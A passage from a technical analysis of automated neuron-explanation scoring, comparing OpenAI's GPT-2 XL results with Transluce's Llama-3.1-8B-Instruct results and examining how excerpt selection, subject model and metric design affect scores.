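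An explanation that mentions only legal citations misses two of the five top excerpts from the small pool but covers all 20 from the large one. Suppose each excerpt has 20 tokens, the neuron activates on two tokens in each top excerpt, and each set also includes five inactive excerpts. With this explanation, a perfect simulator would score 0.83 on the small pool's set and 1 on the large pool's, although the explanation is equally incomplete in both cases.

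Near copies could have a similar effect. A larger pool contains more passages that repeat each other almost word for word, and Choi and colleagues don't mention removing them. If copies of a passage end up in both the training and test parts, an explanation that lists words from the training excerpts will also fit the test excerpts. But a larger pool can also lower scores, for instance if a neuron's strongest excerpts are garbled text with little in common. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of pool size alone for either model's neurons.

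### Points within excerpts and between them

The simulation score pools all tokens from all test excerpts, so a simulator can gain points by predicting which excerpts activate the neuron, which tokens within an excerpt activate it, or both. Chen gives a formula that separates the two contributions.

Write $\eta$ for the correlation between the neuron's activation at each token and its average activation over the excerpt that contains the token. Its square is the share of the variation in activations that lies between excerpts. Write $\hat\eta$ for the same quantity in the simulator's predictions. The score is then

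$$r = \eta\hat\eta\,r_b + r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}.$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation between true and predicted activations after subtracting each excerpt's average from both, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the true and predicted excerpt averages, weighted by excerpt length. The $r_w$ term is the part of the score that comes from predicting differences within excerpts, and the $r_b$ term is the part that comes from predicting differences between them.

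An invented neuron has an activation of 10 at two of the 20 tokens in each top excerpt and 0 everywhere else. Its simulator identifies only which excerpts are active, not which tokens, so it predicts 1 at every token of an active excerpt and 0 elsewhere. These predictions don't vary within an excerpt, so $\hat\eta$ is 1 and the part within excerpts is zero. The simulator also ranks the excerpts perfectly, so $r_b$ is 1 and the score equals $\eta$.

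With five top and five random excerpts, the excerpt averages are 1 and 0, and the overall average is 0.5. The squared distances of the excerpt averages from the overall average, counted once per token, add up to 50. For the activations themselves they add up to 950. With 20 top and five random excerpts, the overall average is 0.8 and the two sums are 80 and 3,680. The scores are

$$r_{5+5} = \sqrt{\frac{50}{950}} \approx 0.23, \qquad r_{20+5} = \sqrt{\frac{80}{3680}} \approx 0.15.$$

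This simulator therefore scores lower on Transluce's mix of excerpts than on OpenAI's. Four fifths of Transluce's excerpts are active, so more of the variation lies within the active excerpts, where the simulator predicts nothing useful.

Other simulators gain from Transluce's mix, depending on the mistakes they make. The table shows the same neuron with three different simulators.

| What the simulator predicts | 5 top, 5 random | 20 top, 5 random |
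|---|---|---|
| Equal activity at every token of the top excerpts, none in the random ones | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Two active tokens in each top excerpt, one of them right, and none in the random ones | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| The right two tokens in each top excerpt, and also two in each random one | 0.69 | 0.88 |

The explanation in the last row is too broad, so the simulator predicts as much activity in random excerpts as in top ones. The explanation scores higher on Transluce's mix because a smaller share of those excerpts is random, so false alarms lower the score less.

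That last case allows a generous estimate of how much the mix of excerpts contributed to the gap between the two studies. If a simulator predicts equal activity in random and top excerpts, its score rises roughly with the square root of the share of top excerpts. Raising that share from a half to four fifths multiplies the score by about 1.26. This would raise OpenAI's average from 0.15 to 0.19, closing 9 percent of the gap. Dividing Transluce's average by the same factor would lower it from 0.61 to 0.48, closing 28 percent of the gap.

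Both figures are probably too high, because real simulators recognise some random excerpts as inactive. If Transluce kept its simulator's predictions, it could check the 0.48 figure by leaving out 15 of the 20 top excerpts and recalculating the score, without running any model again.

### The 30-token header

Transluce's header could also affect the score if its tokens are included in the correlation. Choi and colleagues' description of the correlation implies that they are, but their sample simulator input contains only an explanation and a passage, with no header, so this remains unclear.

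If a neuron never activates on the header, counting the header adds 30 tokens per excerpt where the right prediction is zero. If the three simulators in the table all predict these zeros correctly, the one that predicts only which excerpts are active would score 0.27 instead of 0.15 on the 20-and-five set. The one that gets half of its tokens right would score 0.48 instead of 0.46, and the one with false alarms would gain even less. Quiet header tokens therefore add little to the score of a simulator that already finds some of the right tokens.

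The header matters more for a neuron that activates on it, because the same activations then occur in all 25 excerpts, including the random ones. A simulator that can predict the neuron's response to the header benefits in every excerpt. If the neuron's strongest activation falls in the header, all its excerpts have the same maximum, so ranking them by maximum activation no longer distinguishes them.

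### Rules that ignore the explanation

Chen applied the split to OpenAI's test sets for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. An oracle given each excerpt's true average activation, but no information about individual tokens, scores exactly $\eta$. It averaged 0.288 on these neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations.

A much cruder rule, which uses neither the explanation nor the text, also beat GPT-4. OpenAI's files list each neuron's top five excerpts first, so Chen predicted activity at every token in those five and at none in the others. The rule averaged 0.227 and scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

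The result shows that GPT-4 often failed to distinguish the active excerpts from the inactive ones. If it had only distinguished them and predicted the same activation throughout each active excerpt, its average score would have been higher. The result is not evidence that GPT-4 took a shortcut, because Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data and GPT-4 had no information about the order of the excerpts.

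Chen's averages allow a rough split of GPT-4's score of 0.160 into within-excerpt and between-excerpt parts. For GPT-4, $r_w$ was 0.143, $r_b$ was 0.270 and $\hat\eta$ was 0.296. With these values and the oracle's 0.288, the formula gives about 0.13 within excerpts and 0.02 between them. The split is approximate because the formula holds for each neuron, not for averages over neurons. Still, most of GPT-4's score seems to come from finding the right tokens within excerpts, although it found few of them.

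The same averages suggest how many points GPT-4 missed between excerpts. Suppose it had kept its token predictions within each excerpt but had known every excerpt's true average. If it had also weighted the two kinds of information in the best possible way, its score would have been

$$\sqrt{r_w^2\,(1-\eta^2) + \eta^2} \approx 0.32,$$

twice what it was. OpenAI's average could therefore have doubled without any improvement in locating the active tokens.

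Jev, the commercial model, scored 0.037 higher than GPT-4 on the same explanations. Of that lead, 0.027 came from differences between excerpts and 0.010 from differences within them. Jev's predictions varied more from one excerpt to the next than GPT-4's did ($\hat\eta$ was 0.393), and they followed the true excerpt averages more closely ($r_b$ was 0.322). Jev also found the right tokens slightly more often ($r_w$ was 0.165).

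Chen proposes that researchers publish the score of the best explanation-free rule beside every simulator's score. A simulator's score would count as evidence about an explanation only if it beat that rule and fell to the rule's level or lower when the explanations were shuffled. Jev fails this strict standard. Its score almost vanished when Chen shuffled the explanations, so it clearly uses them, but its average is below the 0.227 scored by the rule that marks the first five excerpts.

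Neither Chen nor Choi and colleagues report an explanation-free rule or an excerpt oracle for Transluce's test sets. A simplified calculation gives some idea of what the oracle would score. Suppose that a share $p$ of the excerpts is active, that a share $q$ of the tokens in those excerpts is active, and that all active tokens have the same activation. Then

$$\eta^2 = \frac{q\,(1-p)}{1-pq}.$$

With OpenAI's mix ($p = 0.5$), an oracle score of 0.288 corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.15, or about ten active tokens in a 64-token excerpt. If Llama's neurons are active on the same share of tokens, the oracle would score about 0.19 with Transluce's mix ($p = 0.8$).

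The part of a score that comes from differences between excerpts can't exceed $\eta$. On this estimate, at least 0.42 of Transluce's 0.61 would have to come from predicting which tokens within an excerpt activate the neuron. The estimate depends on how much of a passage activates the typical Llama neuron. A neuron that stays active through whole passages would give the oracle a higher score, but for the oracle to reach even 0.5 with this mix, the neuron would have to be active on more than 60 percent of the tokens in its top excerpts.

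### The same problem in fuzzing

Chen found stronger rules for answering fuzzing questions without the explanation. In fuzzing, a model judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the explanation. In the fuzzing results that Neuronpedia stores for sparse autoencoder features of GPT-2 small, the middle token is nearly always marked in activating passages and almost never in the others. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is marked was right 97.9 percent of the time (averaged over the activating and the other passages), compared with 83.8 percent for the language models that had read the explanations.

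The stored results do not record which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the program's code. The exact figure depends on that reconstruction. A rule that only counts the marks depends on it less and was right 96.9 percent of the time.

EleutherAI's current tool no longer centres the passages by default, but it always marks the same position in inactive passages. On items that Chen built with that tool, a rule based on this position was right 97.8 percent of the time. The language models did not necessarily rely on such cues. Only 16 stored items per model could show whether it followed the middle token, and on those the models mostly did not. Comparisons between explainers on the same items may therefore still be valid, even though the absolute scores mean little by themselves.

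### Text cut at random points

Neuronpedia's excerpts have a similar problem in simulation. A rule that predicts activity only at the middle token averaged 0.72 on 50 features, compared with 0.48 for Jev using the explanations.

Chen built a test set without this cue by running GPT-2 small on ordinary web text and cutting out 64-token excerpts. For each of 49 features, five excerpts contained an activation at a random position, and five more were random text. The middle-token rule scored 0.003 on this set. A rule that used the best single position for all features, which Chen picked after seeing the activations, scored 0.015.

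On this text, Jev's average of 0.331 consisted of 0.285 from within excerpts and 0.045 from between them. Jev scored well above the excerpt oracle's 0.166, which neither Jev nor GPT-4 did on OpenAI's neurons. A simulator can therefore get most of its score by using the explanation to find the right tokens, at least for these features.

With ten excerpts per feature, chance can still affect scores considerably. Another oracle, which used the true activations to pick the best position for each feature, scored 0.171. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted to simulate, did not clearly score higher.

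Jev scored lower on the randomly cut text than on Neuronpedia's excerpts for 44 of the 49 features. Neuronpedia's excerpts are also shorter and include a smaller share of random text, so the position of the cut may not explain the whole drop. The features' ranking changed less than their scores, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets. The way researchers cut excerpts can therefore raise the average score considerably while leaving the better-explained features near the top.

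A rule that predicts activity only in the middle of each excerpt scored 0.004 on the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, so OpenAI's excerpts do not have the middle-token problem.

### The draw of examples

The position of the cut is one of many settings that can change a score. In 2026, van der Ben and colleagues measured how much several others affect scores for sparse autoencoder features of two models, the small Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual Apertus-8B. They used four text collections, five random draws of examples, two explainers and three paraphrases of each explanation. They scored every combination they ran by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, which measures whether a feature's strongest activations occur only on text that shows the concept.

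The table gives each setting's share of the variation in simulation scores, in percent.

| Setting | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | 50 | 47 |
| Text collection | 38 | 39 |
| Explainer | 5 | 5 |
| Wording of the explanation | 4 | 5 |
| Type of autoencoder | 2 | 3 |

Van der Ben and colleagues attribute 59 percent of the variation on Pythia-160M to the draw of test excerpts in their main text, but 50 percent in their full table. The draw is the largest source of variation either way. The shares in each column of the table add up to 99 percent, so they appear to leave out differences between the features themselves.

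In each draw, the explainer and the simulator used ten texts picked at random from the feature's top 100. One feature of Pythia-160M received almost the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, in all five draws. Its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another no more than expected by chance.

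These results may not apply to OpenAI's and Transluce's neurons, because the simulator in these experiments seems to have had a different task. Van der Ben and colleagues describe it as predicting an activation for each token, but in the prompt they print, they ask it for one number per text. If they used that prompt, each correlation is based on only about ten pairs of numbers, while OpenAI's covers about 640 tokens and Transluce's up to 2,375.

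With so few pairs, chance alone produces large differences in scores. The correlation between two unrelated lists of ten numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.33. Within each of the five draws on Pythia-160M, the features' scores had standard deviations between 0.21 and 0.35. Much of the instability could therefore be noise from the small sample.

Chance of this kind should cancel out in an average over many features, but the averages moved as well.

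| Draw | Average on Pythia-160M | Average on Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 4 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

The Pythia-160M averages cover 239 features, so independent draws for each feature should have given averages within a few hundredths of each other. The averages for the two models also vary across draws in almost the same pattern, although the models share neither features nor activations, so something common to all features must have shifted each draw. One possibility is that the program reused the same random numbers, so that each draw took the same ranks from every feature's list in the same order. A bias in the simulator, such as giving higher numbers to texts near the start, would then have shifted all the scores in the same direction.

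The averages changed much less when other settings varied. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score was 0.705 with the Pile, a large mixed collection, 0.674 with the web collection C4, 0.663 with Wikipedia and 0.567 with computer code. The Pile and C4, the two collections closest to general web text, differ by only 0.03. Transluce's move from GPT-2's training data to FineWeb may therefore have had little effect, since both are web text. None of the four collections resembles the chat logs that make up the other half of Transluce's pool.

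The experiments also give weak evidence that more extreme top excerpts produce higher scores. Pythia-160M's features averaged about 0.7 on the ten strongest texts from the Pile, and 0.19 across five draws of ten texts from the top 100. This would fit the idea that a feature's strongest texts are the easiest to predict, and Transluce's larger pool supplied stronger ones than OpenAI's. But the 0.19 is unreliable because scores shifted between draws for unexplained reasons. The pool here also held only 10,000 texts, so the top 100 were the top 1 percent, while OpenAI's and Transluce's top excerpts all came from the top hundredth of a percent.

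A neuron's score can also change substantially while its explanation stays the same. The percentages do not carry over to neurons, because they depend on a short test, a small pool and random picks from a long list of top texts. OpenAI and Transluce instead used the strongest excerpts in their pools, so chance affected their tests mainly through the contents of the pool and the choice of the five random excerpts.

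### Fresh excerpts for Llama's neurons

The choice of excerpts made little difference when Transluce rescored 100 Llama neurons. Scores on the validation and test excerpts differed by 0.04 on average, and the test scores were often slightly lower. Neurons that scored high on one set also tended to score high on the other, unlike the features in van der Ben and colleagues' draws.

Part of the 0.04 difference comes from luck in choosing the best of 25 explanations rather than from a difference between the excerpts. The 0.04 doesn't explain any of the gap between the two studies, because Transluce's score of 0.61 was measured on test excerpts.

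The comparison changed only the excerpts. The validation and test parts have the same size, balance of chat and web text, header and 20-and-five mix. An explanation that covers only a neuron's strongest pattern would do equally well on both, because the top excerpts in both show that pattern. The small difference in scores between them is therefore no bound on how much Transluce's scores would change with a pool of 60,000 excerpts from GPT-2's training data.

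## How much the model under study matters

Transluce changed the model under study along with the rest of the pipeline, so the two headline averages cannot show which model's neurons were harder to describe. Nobody seems to have published results from running Transluce's full pipeline on GPT-2 XL or OpenAI's original pipeline on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The available evidence comes from smaller experiments, and much of it suggests that Llama should have scored lower than GPT-2 XL.

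### Size, depth and activation function

OpenAI's technique worked worse on larger subject models, so based on size alone, Llama should score below 0.15. OpenAI suspected that later layers caused the decline, but this may not apply to Llama, which has only 32 layers to GPT-2 XL's 48 and is larger because its layers are wider. Llama probably has a disadvantage if something else about large models caused the decline, such as neurons that respond to more abstract content, but not if the extra layers did.

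OpenAI also trained models with different activation functions, and explanations of neurons in some of these models scored higher. Bills and colleagues mention trying a sparse activation function, and Pichat and colleagues report that scores rose with sparsity. A sparse function leaves only a few neurons active at each token, which may push each neuron towards a single meaning. Llama's activation function doesn't limit how many neurons respond at once. OpenAI's result therefore shows that the activation function can affect the score, but not that Llama's raises it.

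### Gated neurons

A Llama neuron's activation is the product of two factors, a design known as gating. The first factor is the function $\text{SiLU}(x) = x/(1+e^{-x})$ applied to a weighted sum called the gate, and the second is another weighted sum. Each sum can be positive or negative, which gives four sign combinations.

| Gate, $u_i \cdot z$ | Other sum, $v_i \cdot z$ | SiLU of the gate | Activation |
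|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28 |

*GLUScope* (2026) presents a tool that shows text examples for each of the four combinations of gate sign and other-sum sign, because they sometimes have quite different functions. Transluce's lists of excerpts with the strongest positive and negative activations mostly cover the combinations with a positive gate. SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so with a negative gate the other sum would have to be around −20 to produce an activation of 5.7. Transluce's descriptions may therefore leave out part of what a neuron does, and its test excerpts would seldom reveal the omission.

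Separate descriptions for the two directions could still raise the scores. Suppose a neuron responds to four unrelated things. In GPT-2 XL, all four produce positive activations and share one list of top excerpts. In Llama, two might produce positive activations and two negative ones, so each description would cover only two. The multiplication could also make a neuron more selective, because a strong response requires both factors to be large. No published work has measured either effect. Choi and colleagues found that a neuron's positive and negative patterns are often related, so the split may not always separate unrelated meanings.

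### Neurons with several meanings

A short calculation shows how much several meanings can cost. Suppose a neuron has $K$ meanings that are equally common in the test excerpts, and that it is active on a share $q$ of all tokens, always with the same strength. The explanation names only one meaning, and the simulator applies it perfectly. The score is then

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{K-q}}.$$

If the neuron is active on a tenth of the tokens, the score is 1 when it has one meaning, 0.69 with two, 0.48 with four and 0.43 with five. Splitting four meanings evenly between two directions would raise the score from 0.48 to 0.69.

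The explainer could instead give a phrase broad enough to cover every meaning, but that phrase would also fit many tokens that don't activate the neuron. If it fits half of all tokens, including all the active ones, the score is 0.33. Listing every meaning would cover them all without fitting so many other tokens, but it would make the explanation longer.

Multiple meanings per neuron probably don't fully explain an average score as low as 0.15. In this calculation, a neuron would need about 40 equally common meanings to score that low, and OpenAI's test had only five top excerpts per neuron. Even if each excerpt showed a different meaning, an explanation that correctly named one of them could score about 0.43. Many of OpenAI's explanations must therefore have missed every meaning or been much too broad, unless GPT-4 failed to use them when simulating the neurons.

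Llama's neurons also have several meanings. Choi and colleagues found neurons described as being about the Bible that were active on text with no biblical content. They suggest this may come from *superposition*, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

It is hard to tell which model has more of these neurons because the count depends on the method. Kopf and colleagues took a neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL that OpenAI's data listed as possibly having a single meaning. They collected 1,000 texts from the top 1 percent of its activations, sorted them into five groups by content and had Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each group. The descriptions included quantities and periods of time, personal experiences, and indefinite articles. Their method always makes five groups, even for a neuron with one meaning, so they measure how similar the five descriptions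 are. By this measure, there is no consistent trend across models in how mixed neurons become with depth.

### One method on several models

Liu and colleagues come closest to changing only the subject model in a pipeline like Transluce's. They drew excerpts from the same chat and web collections, and their simulator was also a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each of four layers per model, they explained the 200 most often active neurons. The table gives simulation scores after their rounds of refinement, from the earliest layer tested to the latest.

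| Subject model | Earliest | Second | Third | Latest | Average | Meanings per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 4.9 |

Gemma's and Llama's average scores differ by 0.16, about a third of the gap between OpenAI's and Transluce's scores. The choice of subject model can therefore change scores substantially even when the pipeline stays the same. The largest model scored lowest, which is consistent with OpenAI's results, but three models from three developers are too few to attribute this to size. All three have gated neurons, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of gating.

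Llama's neurons had about twice as many meanings as the other models' neurons, which might explain Llama's lower scores. The pattern is less clear across Llama's layers. Layer 10 had the most meanings and the lowest score, but layer 31 had the fewest meanings and the second-lowest score.

The counts are also open to question. In a Transluce-style description, one neuron in layer 5 responds to American towns such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near a mention of a university. Liu and colleagues describe the same neuron as responding to the token "Rolla", to towns known for an institution, and to towns anywhere in the world. These look like one meaning at three levels of generality.

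Kopf and colleagues included GPT-2 XL itself in their comparison. They score each description by the probability that the neuron responds more strongly to a text written to fit the description than to a random text, so a score of 0.5 is chance level.

| Descriptions tested | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the five for each neuron | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Average of the five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
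| OpenAI's explanation | 0.64 | not available |
| Other neurons' descriptions, best of five | 0.65 | not reported |
| Other neurons' descriptions, average of five | 0.52 | not reported |

On this test, Llama's neurons were clearly harder to describe than GPT-2 XL's. Llama's average score of 0.52 is no better than what GPT-2 XL's neurons scored with descriptions of other neurons. Llama's best descriptions scored somewhat higher, but their 95 percent confidence interval, 0.63 to 0.78, includes the 0.65 that GPT-2 XL's neurons reached with the wrong descriptions.

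The method may have put Llama at a disadvantage. Kopf and colleagues described only positive activations and chose texts by the neuron's average activation over up to 512 tokens. In a gated neuron like Llama's, strong positive and negative responses in the same text can cancel out in the average. GPT-2's neurons often have negative activations too, but never below about −0.17, so one strong response can't cancel another. A fairer comparison would average positive and negative activations separately.

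### Scores across the layers

OpenAI's scores fell with depth, but Transluce's fell only from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose. If Llama's neurons were like GPT-2 XL's and the new pipeline had raised every score by the same factor, Transluce's scores would have kept falling. Either Llama's later layers are easier to describe than GPT-2 XL's, or the new pipeline helps more in later layers.

Choi and colleagues found a similar rise with all three of their explainers (GPT-4o-mini before distillation, GPT-4o-mini after it, and the distilled Llama), so the choice of explainer can't account for the rise. But they used the same fine-tuned simulator for all three, and it might be better at simulating later neurons.

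Other pipelines give some support to the idea that the rise comes from Llama itself. In Liu and colleagues' results, Llama's score dropped at layer 10, recovered at layer 20, and fell back to 0.41 at the last layer, while Gemma's declined and Qwen's barely changed. Liu and colleagues used a simulator similar to Transluce's, but Kopf and colleagues, who used no simulator, also found that Llama scored higher in the late layer they tested. In most of their other models, the middle layer scored highest.

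In layers 14 to 18 and 30 to 31, Transluce's scores have two peaks, so each of these layers seems to contain one group of neurons that are easy to describe and another that are hard. It is unknown whether the easy group has fewer meanings. Transluce described and scored both directions of each neuron, so the two peaks could also appear because many neurons have one direction that is easy to describe and one that is hard. Its database contains both descriptions for every neuron, so comparing their scores would test this.

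The two peaks also make a layer's average harder to interpret. If half the descriptions in a layer score 0.3 and half score 0.8, the average is 0.55, but no neuron scores close to that. Changing the subject model could raise the average by increasing the share of neurons that are easy to explain, without making the hard ones any easier.

### The missing runs

Transluce came closest to running OpenAI's method on Llama when it compared prompt formats. Choi and colleagues report in a footnote that explanations written from prompts in OpenAI's format scored above OpenAI's average of 0.151. The footnote is attached to the comparison that used a prompted simulator, so the higher score does not seem to depend on fine-tuning the simulator.

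The higher score for Llama's neurons doesn't show that they are easier to describe than GPT-2's, because the explainer and the test also changed. The explainer was GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4 and read more excerpts, and the test contained four top excerpts for every random one. Choi and colleagues do not estimate how much each difference contributed to the higher score.

If Llama's neurons really are harder to explain than GPT-2 XL's, switching to Llama made the gap smaller. For example, if the switch lowered the average score by 0.10, the other changes would have had to raise it by 0.56 to produce the 0.46-point gap.

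Running Transluce's pipeline on GPT-2 XL would cost little. At Transluce's prices, writing and scoring 25 candidate explanations for each of 1,000 neurons in one direction would cost about $23, not counting collecting excerpts or training a new simulator. GPT-2 XL has no chat format, so a researcher would have to leave out the 30-token header, and should rescore some Llama neurons without it for comparison. Retraining the simulator may not be essential, since Liu and colleagues used a simulator built on Llama and got higher scores for Gemma and Qwen than for Llama.

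The reverse run would be harder to reproduce exactly because it needs the 2023 version of GPT-4. A researcher could approximate it by using one current explainer on both models, with OpenAI's prompt, five excerpts and a single explanation per neuron. For the test, a prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could simulate activations on five top and five random excerpts. Chen obtained 0.125 on GPT-2 XL with that simulator and GPT-4's old explanations, so the new GPT-2 XL score could be checked against that figure. If Llama's neurons scored well above GPT-2 XL's, they would be easier to describe under OpenAI's method, and part of Transluce's 0.61 would come from its choice of model.

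## Whether a higher score means a truer explanation

An explanation's *precision* is the share of texts fitting it that activate the neuron. Its *recall* is the share of texts activating the neuron that fit it. The simulation score reflects both, but it depends much more on recall when most of the test excerpts come from the neuron's strongest responses.

### A broad explanation with a perfect score

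EleutherAI illustrates the difference with a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

As an invented example, suppose that "stop" occurs once in 5,000 tokens, and that one in ten of these occurrences follows "don't" or "won't", split evenly between the two. Suppose also that the feature always responds with the same strength, that each top excerpt contains one "stop", and that the simulator applies every explanation perfectly.

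| Explanation | Precision | Recall | Score on 20 top and 5 random excerpts | Score on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.32 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On Transluce's mix of excerpts, the broad explanation scores as well as the correct one, because every "stop" in the top excerpts activates the feature and, about 94 percent of the time, none of the five random excerpts contains "stop". On ordinary text, the broad explanation predicts ten activations for every real one, so it scores lower than the narrow explanation.

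Random excerpts rarely include the near misses that would show that "stop" is too broad. EleutherAI calls random counterexamples a weak signal for precision. Choosing the best of 25 candidates doesn't fix this, because the choice relies on the same score. If the candidates were the first two in the table, Transluce's pipeline would choose the broad one.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests 18 metrics for this kind of bias. It starts with units whose concept is known and a list of the inputs that contain that concept. It then makes the concept too broad by adding random inputs until the list doubles, or too narrow by removing half the list. A sound metric should score the altered concept lower than the original.

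| Metric | Score fell when the concept was too broad | Score fell when the concept was too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation over all inputs | 99.9% of units | 99.4% of units |
| Correlation on half top, half random inputs | 60.3% of units | 87.8% of units |

The formula is the same in both rows, so the choice of inputs causes the failure. The problem is worst for units that are rarely active, because random inputs then almost never contain the concept. Transluce used a larger share of top excerpts than this experiment did, so its score is probably even less sensitive to overly broad explanations.

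### GPT-4's best explanations under a harder test

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues measured precision and recall for GPT-4's highest-scoring explanations. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 in GPT-2 XL whose explanations scored at least 0.8.

To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit an explanation and write a sentence using each one, then checked whether the neuron activated on them. To test recall, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95 percent valid, and removed the rest.

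Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. The average F1 score, which combines the two as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

was 0.56. More than a third of the text that fit an explanation left the neuron inactive, and half of the text that activated the neuron didn't fit. GPT-4 had explained one neuron as responding to days of the week, for example. It activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

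The explanations still scored far higher than explanations paired with random neurons, which had an F1 of 0.00. The test is also strict because it counts any activation above zero as a response. GPT-4 had read only the excerpts with the strongest responses, so weak responses to other text lower its recall.

Among the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so within this group a higher score did not indicate a more accurate explanation. The score may still be informative over its full range, because all of these neurons scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations within such a narrow band tend to be weak.

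Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations identify neurons that GPT-2 XL uses. Suppose the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". A researcher can rerun that prompt but replace a neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer "2001".

The team ran tests of this kind with groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places. The tasks included naming a country's capital and putting a verb in the past tense. The team ranked the neurons in each group by their explanations' scores and overwrote growing shares of them. On most tasks, this changed the model's answers about as often as overwriting random neurons did. Overwriting neurons explained as responding to numbers changed the answers somewhat more often than overwriting random ones.

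Neurons that the team selected by how closely their activations followed the relevant tokens had a much larger effect. So GPT-2 XL does have neurons that matter for these tasks, but GPT-4's explanations were a poor guide to them. The team found no neuron that could change an answer by itself, so an explanation may be right about what activates a neuron even if overwriting that neuron does nothing. The simulation score measures only what activates a neuron, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations do not cover how the model uses it.

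### High scores from untrained models

An explanation can also be accurate without revealing anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with versions whose parameters were random. They trained sparse autoencoders on each version's activations and sampled 100 features per autoencoder. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct explained the features and scored the explanations by fuzzing.

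For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the team fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that repeated words no longer had the same input. Scores fell nearly to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer models had found that scores differed between trained and random versions.

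Features of the random models mostly responded to one token or a few. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model that had not begun training, one feature activated most strongly on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes. A random network can still pass on information about which token it received, which may be enough to produce such a feature. The explanation "the word 'trainers'" would be correct and score high, but it would not describe anything the model had learned.

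In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, and some of these features also had high scores. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that features of trained models are meaningful, not that they are meaningless.

Neurons in a random model might score much lower than these autoencoder features, because an autoencoder searches for directions that are easy to separate and neurons aren't chosen that way. Running Transluce's pipeline on a copy of Llama with random parameters would show the average score possible without any learning, but nobody seems to have published this test.

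### Scores over the whole range of activations

Calculating the correlation over all inputs avoids the bias of top excerpts, but it is expensive if people have to judge which inputs fit the explanation. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this would cost about $600 per explanation for a neuron in an image-recognition model. Earlier studies saved money by showing workers only the images with the highest activations, which measures recall alone.

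Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the cost by sampling informative images more often and then correcting for it. They mostly chose images that strongly activated the neuron and seemed, according to a cheap model, to contain the concept. Write $N$ for the number of images in the collection, $n$ for the number drawn, and $q_i$ for the probability of drawing image $i$. The estimated correlation is

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{1/N}{q_i}\,\tilde a_i\,\tilde c_i,$$

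where $\tilde a_i$ is the neuron's activation and $\tilde c_i$ is the workers' judgement of whether the concept is present. Both are standardised, meaning that the average has been subtracted and the result divided by the standard deviation. An image that was ten times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counts for a tenth as much. OpenAI and Transluce also oversampled strongly activating text, but they gave every excerpt the same weight.

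Another difficulty is that workers gave the wrong answer about 13 percent of the time. For a concept that appears in one image in a thousand, false positives would therefore far outnumber true ones. The team combined two workers' answers per image with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was to appear. With 90 images per explanation, the cost fell to $0.72.

They used this method on five ways of explaining neurons, with 100 neurons from each of two image models.

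| Method | How it produces explanations | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits concepts to the whole range of activations | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches concepts using an image-text model | 0.16 |
| MAIA | A language model that runs its own experiments | 0.12 |
| INVERT | Searches labelled concepts | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | A language model that describes the top images | 0.12 |

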